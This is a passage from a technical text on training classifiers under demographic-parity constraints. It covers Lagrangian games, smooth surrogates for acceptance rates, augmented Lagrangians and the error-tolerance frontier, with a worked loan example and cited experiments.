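Exponentiated gradient returns a mixture of classifiers, and an organisation has to store and maintain all of them. The two Google researchers and their Cornell co-author remark that a mixture of thousands of neural networks would probably be too unwieldy to use. Decisions also become random for some applicants. With ε = 0.25, the best mixture accepts the twelve people in group b with η = 0.4 only half the time, so someone who applies twice with the same documents may get two different answers. A lender can prevent this by making one draw per applicant and storing it, but two identical applicants may still receive different decisions.

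The number of classifiers is easier to reduce. Cotter and colleagues take the classifiers that training has already produced and choose new probabilities p_t for them with a small linear program:

minimise Σ p_t err(h_t), subject to −ε ≤ Σ p_t D(h_t) ≤ ε, p_t ≥ 0 and Σ p_t = 1.

For a problem with m inequalities, some optimal solution gives positive probability to at most m + 1 classifiers. If only k of the inequalities hold with equality, at most k + 1 classifiers are needed. Parity between two groups has two inequalities, but only one can hold with equality when ε is positive, so two classifiers are enough.

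The four rounds of exponentiated gradient above produced three different rules, with gaps of 0.4, 0.1 and −0.2. The linear program gives probability 1/2 to each of the first two and none to the third. This mixture has a gap of 0.25 and an error of 0.234, which is the exact optimum, even though the stopping test was still far from satisfied. The multiplier is the difference in error between the same two rules divided by the difference in their gaps, (0.246 − 0.222)/(0.4 − 0.1) = 0.08. One more fit with this multiplier gives a dual value of 0.234, which proves that no permitted classifier has a lower error.

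In practice a single classifier often does as well. Cotter, Jiang and colleagues (2018), in *Optimization with Non-Differentiable Constraints*, trained linear models to predict who would sign up for a bank product. They divided customers into five age groups and allowed each group's acceptance rate to exceed the overall rate by up to two percentage points. The table gives results on 9,042 test cases for one of their training methods. A negative violation means the model stayed below the limit.

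| Classifier | Test error | Largest violation |
|---|---|---|
| Trained without the constraint | 0.0937 | 0.0152 |
| Mixture of all models | 0.0947 | −0.0031 |
| Reduced mixture | 0.0951 | 0.0019 |
| Last model | 0.0954 | −0.0035 |
| Best single model | 0.0932 | −0.0041 |

The errors differ by less than 0.003, which chance could explain in a test set of this size. The reduced mixture slightly broke the constraint on new data because the linear program uses up all the slack on the training data. Taking the last model is riskier than it appears from the table, since with another training method, the last model for the same data predicted the more common label for everyone. A developer who wants a single classifier should therefore compare all the models from the run instead of keeping the last one.

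### Several criteria at once

In 2026, Boubekraoui and colleagues extended exponentiated gradient to more than two labels and to several fairness criteria at once. Each additional inequality gets its own score, and all the multipliers share the cap B. Their convergence theorem also allows for an imperfect learner. If every weighted fit comes within τ of the best possible value, the final distance from equilibrium grows by at most τ.

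For the problem treated here, with two labels and demographic parity alone, their method is the same as the original. It becomes useful when a developer also wants equalised odds. On the Adult census data, the original method with a parity constraint increased the differences in error rates between men and women. Targeting both criteria reduced both kinds of disparity on all three two-label datasets, but it generally reduced the gap in acceptance rates less than targeting parity alone.

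The published stopping test needs correction before use. It subtracts the mixture's value from the highest value of the Lagrangian over all classifiers, but the learner's possible gain depends on the lowest. It also doesn't check whether the multiplier player could gain. In the first round of the worked example, the threshold rule is a best response to λ = 0, so a test of the learner's side alone would pass even though the gap exceeds the tolerance by 0.15. The original algorithm avoids this by testing both players.

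### Neural networks and the duality gap

Neural networks do not fit this game well, because gradient training is not guaranteed to find the best response and most developers want a single network at the end. They therefore update both players during training, a method called gradient descent-ascent. Each step moves the network's parameters slightly in the direction that lowers err + λD, and changes each multiplier by s times the current violation. Both err and D are smooth substitutes here, since counts of decisions have no useful gradient. The program can make the two updates simultaneously, or update the multipliers first and use their new values to update the network.

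For a single network, the error and the gap are not convex functions of the parameters, so the best dual value may be lower than the lowest permitted error, as it is for deterministic rules in the worked population. When this duality gap exists, the game has no equilibrium in which the learner uses one network. Cotter and colleagues illustrate this with a strictly concave objective whose two parameters range over a rectangle. Three linear inequalities restrict the permitted points to a triangle inside it. For any multipliers, the Lagrangian is lowest at a corner of the rectangle, and every corner violates at least one of the inequalities. The multiplier player can therefore always gain by raising a multiplier, and the process never settles.

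Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, use an example with one variable. The task is to minimise cos x for x between 0 and π/2, subject to a limit on sin x, here 0.5. As x increases, cos x falls and sin x rises, so the solution is the largest permitted value, x = π/6, where cos x = 0.866. Now replace the limit with a fixed penalty c and minimise

cos x + c sin x.

This function is concave on the interval, so its minimum is at one of the ends. Its value is 1 at x = 0 and c at x = π/2. If c is below 1, the minimum is at π/2, where sin x = 1 exceeds the limit. If c is above 1, the minimum is at 0, where the objective is higher than it needs to be. No value of c puts the minimum at π/6. Setting c to the constrained problem's Lagrange multiplier, 0.577, makes π/6 the maximum of the penalised objective.

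A mixture avoids the difficulty here too. Choosing x = 0 or x = π/2 with equal probability gives an average of 0.5 for sin x and 0.5 for cos x, the latter well below 0.866.

The worked population has a similar case at ε = 0.05. The best deterministic rule accepts the eighteen people in group a with η = 0.9 and the twelve in group b with η = 0.4, but refuses the eight in group b with η = 0.8. Both acceptance rates are 0.3 and the error is 0.33. No λ produces this rule, because the best response to any λ accepts stronger applicants in a group before weaker ones. This favours the penalty, since randomising among applicants with the same η meets the same tolerance with an error of 0.252, and no lender would want to explain why it refused stronger applicants and accepted weaker ones from the same group.

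### The case against fixed penalties

Many developers of neural networks add a constraint to the objective with a fixed weight chosen in advance, which amounts to setting the multiplier's step size to zero in the update above. Ramirez and colleagues argue against this practice whenever a requirement must be met. They object to its failure on non-convex problems and to the computation needed to choose the weight. The weight sets how much error is traded for a reduction in violation, so a developer can learn what level of violation it produces only by training the network. In one of their experiments, on a network that had to lose half its connections, a bisection search for the weight took seven full training runs.

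They also compared the two approaches on 400 points in the plane, using a linear classifier whose average predicted probability of one class had to be at least 70%. They tried the same twenty numbers, from 0 to 100, as fixed weights and as step sizes for the multiplier. The fixed weight that came closest to the target gave 75%, with an accuracy of 74%. Fifteen of the step sizes reached 70%, with an accuracy of 84%, and the other five, including zero, were too small to reach it in 10,000 steps. In most of the successful runs the multiplier ended at 1.83, between the neighbouring grid values of 1 and 2.15. The experiment shows that the step size is much easier to choose than the weight, though Ramirez and colleagues acknowledge that a finer grid might have contained a suitable weight.

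Their third argument is that a constraint makes developers more accountable. It sets a level that others can check, and anyone who relaxes it has to change that level openly. Lowering a penalty weight also relaxes the requirement, but it looks like routine tuning.

The paper lists five objections to its own position. A penalty may describe the problem better when the quantity is a preference without a clear threshold. Fixed penalties fit existing training software, and they often give acceptable results after moderate tuning. Constrained training can be hard because small batches give noisy estimates of the violation and the updates may oscillate or diverge. A constraint that holds on the training data may also fail on new data. Ramirez and his co-authors accept all five as limits but answer that penalties share the last two problems. On convenience, they measured an increase in running time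 of about 5% in one experiment and 2% in another.

The objection about tuning is weaker for demographic parity between two groups because there is only one weight to find. When the learner finds the best response, the gap never increases as the weight rises, so bisection works. Grid search is itself a series of fixed penalties. The accountability argument does not apply either if the developer announces ε first and checks every model against it. The tuning objection is stronger when there are many constraints. Cotter and colleagues point out that penalty weights interact, whereas a requirement such as 80% recall in India (the classifier finds 80% of the positive cases there) keeps its meaning however many others a developer adds.

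### Damping the oscillation

Ordinary multiplier updates overshoot because they depend only on accumulated violations. The multiplier keeps rising until the violation has disappeared, and by then it is too high. A proportional–integral (PI) controller adds a term proportional to the current violation, so the multiplier starts to fall as soon as the violation shrinks. Ramirez and colleagues used this method to recover the correct solution of the cosine problem at all eight limits they tried, from 0.1 to 0.8. With ordinary updates, the values circled the solution or got stuck at an end of the interval.

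The damped update is equivalent to another technique, the augmented Lagrangian, which adds a charge for the square of the violation. Write x for D(h) − ε. The ordinary charge λ₊x becomes

λ₊x + αx²,

where α > 0 sets the strength of the new term. When x falls below −λ₊/(2α), the charge stays constant, so a classifier earns no further refund for extra slack.

In the worked population, this closes the duality gap for deterministic rules, so the best dual value now equals the lowest permitted error. With α = 2 and λ₊ = 0, the threshold rule has a value of 0.222 + 2 × 0.15² = 0.267. The rule with a parity gap of 0.1 incurs no penalty and has the lowest value, 0.246.

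The multiplier still matters when the classifier can vary its acceptance probabilities smoothly. With α = 2 and λ₊ = 0, the lowest value occurs at a gap of 0.27, because the squared penalty on a small violation is close to zero. The usual update then adds 2α times the violation, or 4 × 0.02 = 0.08, to the multiplier. At λ₊ = 0.08, the ordinary Lagrangian is the same whether the twelve people with η = 0.4 are accepted or rejected. Adding the squared term makes it optimal to accept half of them, which gives a gap of exactly 0.25.

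The square of the gap contains products of different people's decisions, so the objective is no longer a sum with one term per person, and standard learners cannot optimize it through class weights. The method therefore suits networks trained with gradients better than decision trees.

*AL-COLE* (Boero, Hounie and Ribeiro, 2025) proves that the augmented Lagrangian removes the duality gap for a broad class of learning problems. The losses must be continuous, the objective must be bounded below, and the parameter values that nearly satisfy the constraints and give a low enough objective must form a closed and bounded set. If the multipliers also stay bounded, successive models approach the constrained optimum without averaging. The proof assumes that each round gets close to the global minimum of the augmented Lagrangian, which gradient training of a network does not ensure. Acceptance rates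 jump when a decision flips, so the continuity condition holds only if a smooth substitute replaces them.

Boero and colleagues used the COMPAS data on reoffending and limited how much a prediction may change when a person's recorded sex or race changes. This constraint differs from demographic parity, but the multipliers behave comparably. Under the ordinary method they kept oscillating, most strongly for the constraints that were hardest to satisfy, while the augmented method gave smoother curves. In the last augmented model, 1.5% of predictions changed with recorded sex, compared with 7.6% in the last ordinary model, and the augmented model was slightly more accurate. A random draw from the ordinary models performed about as well as the single augmented model, so the main benefit of the augmented method was having only one network to store and deploy.

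## Smooth substitutes for acceptance rates

Many classifiers, including neural networks, compute a score f(x) for each case and accept the case if the score is positive. Gradient-based training can't optimize the acceptance rate directly because the rate has no useful gradient. A small change in the parameters shifts every score slightly but usually moves none of them across zero, so the rate stays the same and its gradient is zero. When a score does cross zero, the rate jumps and its gradient is undefined.

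In the worked population, let the score be the log-odds of repayment, log(η/(1 − η)), which is what an accurate logistic regression would return. It is positive exactly when η is above 1/2. The twelve people in group b with η = 0.4 have a score of −0.41. If their score rises to −0.01, the gap stays at 0.4, but it drops to 0.1 as soon as the score passes zero. Until then, the term λD has no effect on the gradient, however large λ is.

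An error count has the same defect, which ordinary training avoids by minimising a smooth loss, and the class-weighted form of the Lagrangian can use that loss with different weights. The alternative is to keep the penalty term and replace each acceptance with a surrogate g(f), a smooth function of the score. The surrogate gap is then

D_g = average of g(f) in group a − average of g(f) in group b.

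D_g would equal D if g were the step function that jumps from 0 to 1 at a score of zero. With any other g, D_g is a different quantity, so keeping D_g within the tolerance does not guarantee that D is within it.

### Average scores

The simplest surrogate is the score itself, g(f) = f. Zafar et al. (2017) proposed limiting the covariance between group membership and score. This covariance equals π_aπ_b times the difference between the groups' average scores. If the scores are linear in the parameters, so is the constraint, and training with a convex loss remains a convex problem.

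But groups with equal average scores can have very different acceptance rates. Suppose three people in group a have scores of −1, −1 and 2, and three in group b have scores of 1, 1 and −2. Both averages are zero, so the constraint holds even at a tolerance of zero, but the acceptance rate is 1/3 in group a and 2/3 in group b.

Lohaus, Perrot and von Luxburg (2020), in *Too Relaxed to Be Fair*, point out that this constraint ignores the intercept, the constant that a model adds to every score. Adding 1.5 to all six scores leaves the difference in averages at zero, but the classifier now accepts everyone in group a and two of the three in group b, so the gap in acceptance rates changes from −1/3 to 1/3. Rescaling the scores changes the surrogate but no decisions. The log-odds in the worked population have a surrogate gap of 1.17, and dividing every score by ten reduces it to 0.117.

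Flexible models make the problem worse. Lohaus and colleagues trained kernel classifiers, which can draw curved boundaries, on 1,000 people from the Adult census data. A tighter limit on the average scores reduced the real gap in acceptance rates when strong regularisation kept the model simple, but had almost no effect when the model was complex. Their explanation is that a complex model can satisfy the constraint by changing the scores of a few people a great deal, which leaves nearly all decisions unchanged.

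Yao, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding Fairness Surrogate Functions in Algorithmic Fairness*, found that people with extreme scores under logistic classifiers made up 7.6% of the test cases in Adult, 5.1% in COMPAS and 0.8% in a bank-marketing dataset. The classifiers accepted almost all of these people. An average of scores can depend heavily on these few people, although each counts only once in an acceptance rate.

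### Convex bounds

A surrogate that is never smaller than the real gap would at least be safe. Zhang, Wu and Wu (2019), in *Fairness-aware Classification*, construct one from the sum used earlier for the doubled data set:

D = P(f > 0|a) + P(f ≤ 0|b) − 1.

They replace each acceptance in group a with the hinge function max(0, 1 + f) and each refusal in group b with max(0, 1 − f). The result, U₊, is convex for linear scores and never below D, so U₊ ≤ ε guarantees D ≤ ε. Swapping the groups gives a bound U₋ on −D. Each direction of the constraint therefore has its own surrogate. (An earlier method by Zafar and colleagues used one hinge-like function for both groups. That makes the constraint convex in one group and concave in the other, and the available solvers find only local optima.)

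The guarantee is hard to use because the bounds are so loose. For the threshold rule in the worked population, U₊ is 2.4, although no gap can exceed 1. In fact, no classifier can keep both bounds at or below a tolerance ε less than 1, and a constraint with ε of 1 or more excludes nothing. For every score f, max(0, 1 + f) + max(0, 1 − f) is at least 2. U₊ + U₋ is the sum of this quantity's averages in the two groups, minus 2, so it is also at least 2, and at least one of the bounds must be 1 or more. Other convex upper bounds do no better, because their values at f and −f average at least their value at zero, which must be 1 or more.

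Zhang and colleagues convert the tolerance into looser limits on the surrogates. Lohaus and colleagues tried the converted limits on a small artificial dataset and found that the problem had no solution even with a tolerance of 1.13 in each direction. Zhang and colleagues still reached smaller gaps on Adult and a Dutch census than either of Zafar's methods did, by varying the limits. Training with the hinge can evidently reduce the gap, even though the hinge's value measures the gap poorly.

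Imposing only the bound on the violated side makes the problem solvable but overcorrects. U₊ is at least 1 plus the difference in average scores, so with ε = 0.1, group a's average score must be at least 0.9 below group b's.

### Sigmoids

The sigmoid σ(αf) = 1/(1 + exp(−αf)) rises smoothly from 0 to 1, so no one's score can count for more than a full acceptance. The number α sets its steepness. With α = 1 and log-odds as scores, σ(f) equals η. The surrogate gap of the threshold rule is then the difference in base rates, 0.2, while the real gap is 0.4. A developer who applied a tolerance of 0.25 to this surrogate would conclude that the rule complies.

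A steeper sigmoid is more accurate but eventually loses its gradient, as the table shows for the same scores.

| α | Surrogate gap | Slope at η = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.200 | 0.24 |
| 5 | 0.331 | 0.51 |
| 10 | 0.390 | 0.17 |
| 50 | 0.400 | 0.00000008 |

At α = 50 the surrogate is as useless for training as the step function it replaces, an effect Yao and colleagues warn about. In their experiments with linear classifiers on Adult, COMPAS and the bank data, a sigmoid with adjustable steepness gave smaller gaps than the unbounded surrogates, and its results varied less between runs.

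Khatti, Robinson and Curtis (2025), in *Fair Supervised Learning Through Constraints on Smooth Nonconvex Unfairness-Measure Surrogates*, nevertheless trained successfully at α = 50. They used a hard constraint on the surrogate to require one group's acceptance rate to be at least a chosen fraction of the other's. With α = 1, the sigmoid missed the chosen fraction by a wide margin, while a ramp with rounded corners nearly achieved it. With α = 50, both came very close, on Adult and on law-school data.

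Such a steep function probably worked because the scores are always small. The networks output a probability, and the score is its distance from the threshold. If the scores in the worked population are η − 1/2, the sigmoid with α = 1 gives a surrogate gap of only 0.049. With α = 50 it gives 0.396, and the slope at η = 0.4 is still 0.33. A value of α taken from one paper may therefore be far too high or too low for another model.

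How large can the remaining discrepancy be? Suppose every surrogate value is within γ of the decision it stands for, so at most γ for refusals and at least 1 − γ for acceptances. Each group's rate is then off by at most γ, and

|D| ≤ |D_g| + 2γ.

Khatti and colleagues state a stronger bound with γ in place of 2γ, and Yao and colleagues state one that also halves the surrogate term. Both bounds fail when γ = 0.25 and the surrogate values are 0.75, 0 and 0 in group a and 0.25 for all three people in group b. (A sigmoid can come as close to 0 as needed.) The group averages are equal, so both bounds limit the gap in acceptance rates to 0.25. But the classifier accepts one person in group a and nobody in group b, a gap of 1/3.

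Yao and colleagues also propose correcting a surrogate during training by multiplying its values in one group by a factor, which they update so that the surrogate gap matches the real one. This reduced the gap for unbounded surrogates but sometimes increased it slightly for sigmoids. *Differentiable Optimization Layers for Guaranteed Fairness in Deep Learning* (May 2026) still describes existing surrogate methods as enforcing only an approximation of the constraint or as unsuitable for neural networks.

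### Searching for the penalty strength

Lohaus and colleagues responded to these failures with SearchFair, which sets no limit on the surrogate. It minimises the sum of a convex loss, a regularisation term and λ times a convex approximation of the signed gap. It then measures the trained classifier's real gap and adjusts λ. If group a is ahead at λ = 0 and group b is ahead at λ = 1, a binary search looks for a value in between at which the gap is zero.

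The method relies on a theorem that the gap changes continuously with λ. One of its conditions is that hardly anyone has a score of exactly zero. The population in the worked example violates this condition because the scores of twelve identical people cross zero together. The theorem does not bound how much accuracy the classifier loses.

In experiments on six datasets, with group membership hidden from the classifier, SearchFair always reached a gap close to zero. Only the method of Cotter and colleagues matched it. The methods that limit average scores often left large gaps, especially with flexible kernels. On Adult, every method that achieved parity predicted nearly the same label for everyone, so those results are little help in judging which method selects people well.

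In 2021, Bendekgey and Sudderth, in *Scalable and Stable Surrogates for Flexible Classifiers with Fairness Constraints*, showed that the search can fail. With some surrogates, no λ reverses the gap before training breaks down. The cause is visible in the worked population if the surrogate is the average log-odds. Take the eight people in group b with η = 0.8, whom the threshold rule already accepts. Raising their score by one unit adds at most 0.016 to the average log loss, because 1.6 of them would not repay, and it lowers the surrogate gap by 8/40 = 0.2. Once λ exceeds 0.016/0.2 = 0.08, the reward is greater than the cost at every score. Training then raises their score without end, and the objective has no minimum. (The best multiplier for ε = 0.25 is also 0.08, but only by coincidence.)

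Regularisation keeps the scores finite, but they may still grow large enough to ruin the model. In an artificial example, Bendekgey and Sudderth trained a linear classifier with this surrogate to a gap of 0.03 and an accuracy of 0.74. Adding one distant member of group b, whom the unconstrained classifier already labelled correctly, reduced accuracy to 0.53 at the same gap. On Adult, the model broke down at about λ = 0.066 because of a single feature that marks the 4% of people who work in protective services. A network trained from scratch on celebrity photographs broke down almost immediately.

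SearchFair's default surrogate, the hinge bound U₊, cannot fail in this way because it never falls below −1. But Lohaus and colleagues allowed any convex approximation that produces both positive and negative gaps, and their continuity proof does not cover neural networks. Bendekgey and Sudderth also compared SearchFair's kernel classifiers with deep networks on a set of face photographs, and found that the restriction to convex training greatly reduced accuracy.

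They propose three replacements:

- The log-sigmoid difference uses the log loss itself as the surrogate and reproduces the class weights derived earlier. It stays convex for linear scores while λ is at most the smaller group's share, 0.4 in the worked population.
- The log-sigmoid sum is a smooth version of U₊. It cannot break down, but it gave poorer probability estimates, perhaps because it penalises confident predictions.
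- The plain sigmoid cannot break down either, but was slightly less accurate on large image and text datasets.

The log-sigmoid difference has the weakest guarantee of the three surrogates but performed very well in the experiments. For all three, Bendekgey and Sudderth recommend raising λ until the real gap is within ε, instead of choosing a limit for the surrogate.

### The proxy-Lagrangian

Cotter and colleagues make the same division in the training game. The player who chooses the model needs a gradient of the constraint, and can get one from a surrogate. The player who chooses the multipliers needs only the constraint's value, and can calculate it from the true acceptance rates by counting decisions.

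With the plain sigmoid and ε = 0.25, the threshold rule in the worked population has a surrogate gap of 0.2 and a real gap of 0.4. If both players use the surrogate, the constraint has 0.05 of slack and λ₊ stays at zero. If the multiplier player uses the real gap instead, the constraint is violated by 0.15 and λ₊ rises. The sigmoid's gradient then moves the scores, and λ₊ keeps rising until the real gap is at most 0.25.

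The formal version requires surrogates that are upper bounds, so it does not cover this plain sigmoid. Let ℓ(h) be a smooth loss. The multiplier player chooses three non-negative weights that add up to 1. The model player minimises

w₀ℓ(h) + w₊(U₊ − ε) + w₋(U₋ − ε),

while the multiplier player maximises

w₊(D − ε) + w₋(−D − ε).

Dividing the weights by w₀ gives the earlier multipliers, for instance λ₊ = w₊/w₀. The multiplier player moves weight away from the loss when the classifier violates the real constraint, and returns all of it when both inequalities hold with slack.

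The result is a mixture of models. Let R_h and R_w be the average regrets of the model player and the multiplier player, and let w̄₀ be the average weight on the loss. The mixture violates the real constraint by at most R_w/w̄₀, and its loss is at most (R_h + R_w)/w̄₀ above that of the best model that satisfies the *surrogate* constraints.

The second half of this guarantee is weaker than in the original game, where the comparison is with every model that satisfies the real constraint. Cotter and colleagues acknowledge that it is no better than if both players had used the surrogate. For parity it can be empty, because with convex upper bounds and ε below 1, no model satisfies both surrogate constraints. There is then nothing to compare with, and w̄₀ may be close to zero. A bounded ramp that rises from 0 to 1 between scores of −1 and 0 avoids this, since a classifier that gives everyone a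 score of −1 then satisfies both constraints. But the ramp is not convex, and the convergence proof for gradient training assumes a convex loss and convex surrogates.

The two players' aims are also no longer exactly opposed, so the game is not zero-sum, and computing an ordinary equilibrium is hard in general. Cotter and colleagues instead use a weaker kind of equilibrium, which requires the multiplier player to have low swap regret. Swap regret measures how much more the player would have gained by replacing every use of one option with another throughout the run. The dual lower bound also no longer holds, because a classifier within the real tolerance may have U₊ above ε, so the model player's minimum can exceed the lowest permitted error.

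Using the true rates can save a good deal of accuracy. Cotter and colleagues trained linear models on Adult and required the true positive rates for women, men, black people and white people to each be at least 95% of the overall rate. The table gives test results for the two groups that fell short without the constraint.

| Training | Test error | Women's rate / overall | Black people's rate / overall |
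|---|---|---|---|
| No constraint | 14.2% | 89.5% | 81.6% |
| Hinge for both players, 100 models | 16.3% | 114% | 126% |
| Hinge for both players, 3 models | 15.5% | 106% | 111% |
| True rates for the multipliers, 100 models | 14.4% | 94.1% | 94.9% |
| True rates for the multipliers, 3 models | 14.2% | 94.4% | 94.9% |

When both players used the hinge, training overshot the requirement and the error rose. With true rates, training stopped near 95%, and the three-model mixture had the same error as the unconstrained model. The mixture met the requirement with no margin on the training data and missed it slightly on the test data. The experiment used one-sided equal-opportunity limits, so it does not test the two-sided parity constraint.

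### A benchmark that constrains losses

Some methods for neural networks avoid acceptance rates and constrain a quantity that is already continuous. Kliachkin, Lepšová and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Stochastic Approximation Algorithms for Fairness-Constrained Training of Deep Neural Networks*, limit the difference between the groups' average log losses. They used US census data on 17,917 people in Oklahoma to predict who earns more than $50,000. The groups were white and non-white people, with base rates of 30.8% and 20.7%, and race was not an input to the network.

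The comparison covered four algorithms for constrained training. Stochastic Ghost chooses each step by solving small optimisation problems on random batches. ALM uses an augmented Lagrangian, and SSL-ALM adds a term that keeps successive models close together. Switching Subgradient lowers the loss when the constraint holds on a batch and otherwise reduces the constraint violation. The baselines were ordinary training and training with a fixed penalty on differences in accuracy.

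Their "independence" measure is the average distance between each group's acceptance rate and the mean of the group rates. With two groups, each distance is half the gap, so the last column of the table doubles the published figure. All values are test averages over ten runs.

| Method | Error | Independence | Absolute gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.209 | 0.098 | 0.196 |
| Fixed penalty | 0.211 | 0.091 | 0.182 |
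| Stochastic Ghost | 0.239 | 0.086 | 0.172 |
| ALM | 0.244 | 0.058 | 0.116 |
| SSL-ALM | 0.223 | 0.083 | 0.166 |
| Switching Subgradient | 0.212 | 0.103 | 0.206 |

Kliachkin and colleagues consider ALM and SSL-ALM the best compromises. ALM reduced the gap most but had the highest error, 3.5 percentage points above ordinary training. Switching Subgradient barely changed the gap, even though the training curves show that it satisfied the loss constraint better than any other method.

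That combination is possible because groups with similar losses can have different acceptance rates. In the worked population, the average log loss of the accurate logistic model is 0.500 in group a and 0.465 in group b. The difference of 0.035 is already within a limit of 0.05, so imposing that limit would leave the model and its acceptance-rate gap of 0.4 unchanged. The benchmark therefore compares ways of solving a constrained training problem, and any reduction in the demographic-parity gap is a side effect. Kliachkin and colleagues add that no existing algorithm has a convergence guarantee for a problem as general as theirs, in which the objective and constraints are non-convex, non-smooth and known only from random samples.

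## How the tolerance changes accuracy

A parity constraint usually adds errors, and how many depends on the tolerance. Write V(ε) for the lowest achievable error at tolerance ε:

V(ε) = min err(h) over h in H, subject to |D(h)| ≤ ε.

The error–tolerance curve plots the lowest achievable error against ε. Menon and Williamson study it as the "fairness frontier", measured as the excess over the unconstrained error. They stress that it is a property of the problem, not of any particular training method. A trained model's true error and demographic-parity gap place it on or above the curve.

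### The shape of the curve

V never rises as ε grows, because a looser tolerance only adds candidate classifiers. For example, any classifier that satisfies |D| ≤ 0.1 also satisfies |D| ≤ 0.2.

If the learner may randomise, V is also convex, which means that the curve never rises above a straight line joining two of its points. Take two tolerances ε₁ and ε₂ with best classifiers h₁ and h₂, and use h₁ with probability t and h₂ otherwise. The mixture has an error of tV(ε₁) + (1 − t)V(ε₂). Its gap is the same weighted average of the two gaps, so it lies within a tolerance of tε₁ + (1 − t)ε₂. The best classifier at that tolerance does at least as well as the mixture:

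V(tε₁ + (1 − t)ε₂) ≤ tV(ε₁) + (1 − t)V(ε₂).

If the tolerance is reduced in equal steps, each step lowers accuracy by at least as much as the one before. Zeng and colleagues prove the same result for every disparity measure that is linear in the acceptance probabilities.

Strong duality gives the slope. For a fixed λ, the dual value is the minimum of err(h) + λD(h), less ε|λ|. As a function of ε this is a straight line with slope −|λ|, and V(ε) is the height of the highest such line. The line for the best λ touches the curve at ε and never rises above it elsewhere. Wherever the curve is smooth, it must have the same slope as the line:

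V′(ε) = −|λ|.

In the worked population, the curve has a corner at ε = 0.1. Several lines with different slopes touch the curve there, so any λ from 0.08 to 0.12 is optimal.

A developer who has solved the problem at one tolerance can use the line to estimate the error at others. The estimate can be too low but never too high. In the worked population, the solution at ε = 0.25 has λ = 0.08 and an error of 0.234. The line gives estimates of 0.254 at exact parity and 0.214 at a tolerance of 0.5, where the true errors are 0.258 and 0.222.

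The accuracy curve is flat once ε reaches the absolute gap of the unconstrained classifier, because that classifier then satisfies the constraint. When some people have η = 1/2, several classifiers share the lowest error, and the flat part begins at the smallest absolute gap among them.

### Whose decisions change

For the 100 loan applicants, the curve has three straight pieces.

| Tolerance | V(ε) | Slope | Change as ε falls |
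|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 or more | 0.222 | 0 | none |
| 0.4 to 0.1 | 0.222 + 0.08(0.4 − ε) | −0.08 | the twelve people in b with η = 0.4 gain acceptance |
| 0.1 to 0 | 0.246 + 0.12(0.1 − ε) | −0.12 | six of the eighteen people in a with η = 0.6 lose acceptance |

Exact parity has an error of 0.258, or 3.6 more errors per 100 applicants than the unconstrained rule. Closing the first 0.3 of the gap adds 2.4 of these errors, and closing the last 0.1 adds the other 1.2. All eighteen people whose decisions change are equally close to η = 1/2, so each change adds 0.2 expected errors. Decisions in group b change first only because the group is smaller, so each change moves its acceptance rate further.

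Sakata and Fukuchi (2026) prove a general version of this count in *Fair Classification with Efficient and Post-hoc Controllable Fairness-Accuracy Trade-off*. When the tolerance is loosened from exact parity, the accuracy gained is the sum of |2η − 1| over everyone whose decision changes, divided by the size of the population. In the example, the first six people, each with |2η − 1| = 0.2, add 0.012, and the next twelve add 0.024. Menon and Williamson have a similar formula that starts from the unconstrained rule.

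Many real curves should leave the flat part more gently than this one. The worked population has nobody with η between 0.4 and 0.6, so even the first change costs something. Suppose instead that 1% of each group had an η in every band of width 0.01 near 1/2. A small λ moves the thresholds by λ/(2π_a) and λ/(2π_b), so it narrows the gap by Kλ, where

K = 1/(2π_a) + 1/(2π_b) = 2.08.

The multiplier λ is the error added per unit of further narrowing, so narrowing the gap by r adds r²/(2K) to the error. A reduction of 0.05 would add 0.0006 and a reduction of 0.10 would add 0.0024, four times as much. When many cases are close to the decision threshold, a modest constraint adds almost no error.

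### What a sweep over λ misses

Training one deterministic classifier for each λ finds only the corners of the curve. In the worked population, the points on the sloping pieces correspond to only two values, λ = 0.08 and λ = 0.12, and even at those values a deterministic learner returns one of the two neighbouring corners.

The sweep therefore gives only the rule with a gap of 0.1 for tolerances between 0.1 and 0.4. It gives no useful rule for tolerances below 0.1, because the next rule has a gap of −0.2. Mixing two neighbouring rules produces gaps between theirs. Using the rule with a gap of 0.1 two thirds of the time and the one with a gap of −0.2 the rest of the time gives exact parity and an error of 0.258.

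The sweep over λ can also stop at the value that gives exact parity, because Zeng and colleagues prove that the multipliers between zero and that value cover every point on the frontier. In the example, the rules with λ above 0.12 have both a higher error and a larger absolute gap than the rule at λ = 0.10.

Choosing among finished classifiers has a similar limitation. *Bayesian Learning to Select Fair Classifiers* (Kher, Do and colleagues, 2026) scores each candidate by its accuracy minus λ times its absolute gap, minus any fee for using it. The candidates can be trained models, large language models or human labellers. The highest-scoring candidate changes only at certain breakpoints in λ, and the experiments test values just below, at and just above each breakpoint.

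Some useful classifiers are not the best candidate at any λ. Suppose the lender can choose between the threshold rule, the rule with a gap of 0.1, and a third classifier with a gap of 0.25 and an error of 0.240. The third beats the threshold rule only when λ is above 0.12, and beats the other rule only when λ is below 0.04. But it is the best of the three for a lender who has a tolerance of 0.25 and does not want to randomise. Kher and colleagues treat λ as a policy preference, the amount of accuracy someone is willing to give up for parity. People who state their preference as a limit on the gap should compare the candidates with that limit directly.

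### When the curve is not convex

The proof of convexity uses mixtures of classifiers, so it doesn't apply to deterministic classifiers. In the worked population, their curve is a step function. The table compares it with the curve for randomised classifiers and the curve for a group-blind classifier that uses only whether an applicant is strong, middling or weak.

| Tolerance | Randomised, sees the group | Deterministic, sees the group | Randomised, blind |
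|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 0.222 | 0.222 | 0.246 |
| 0.25 | 0.234 | 0.246 | 0.246 |
| 0.10 | 0.246 | 0.246 | 0.246 |
| 0.05 | 0.252 | 0.330 | 0.342 |
| 0 | 0.258 | 0.330 | 0.438 |

With deterministic rules, the lowest achievable error falls in steps as the tolerance increases, by 0.084 at a tolerance of 0.1 and by 0.024 at 0.4. A developer restricted to these rules may therefore gain a lot of accuracy from a tiny increase in tolerance, or none from a large one. In a large population with many different values of η, the steps are small, so the restriction to deterministic rules matters much less.

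Convexity also depends on how the constraint measures disparity. Menon and Williamson warn that their proof does not cover the ratio of the two acceptance rates. Suppose group b's rate must be at least ρ times group a's. In the worked population, accepting people in group b with η = 0.4 is enough up to ρ = 5/6. Beyond that, group a's rate has to fall to 0.5/ρ, and the lowest error is

0.318 − 0.06/ρ.

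The slope of the accuracy loss falls from 0.086 at ρ = 5/6 to 0.060 at ρ = 1, so the final steps towards equal rates reduce accuracy less than the steps just before them. This cannot happen when the constraint limits the difference between the rates.

### Features that predict both the label and the group

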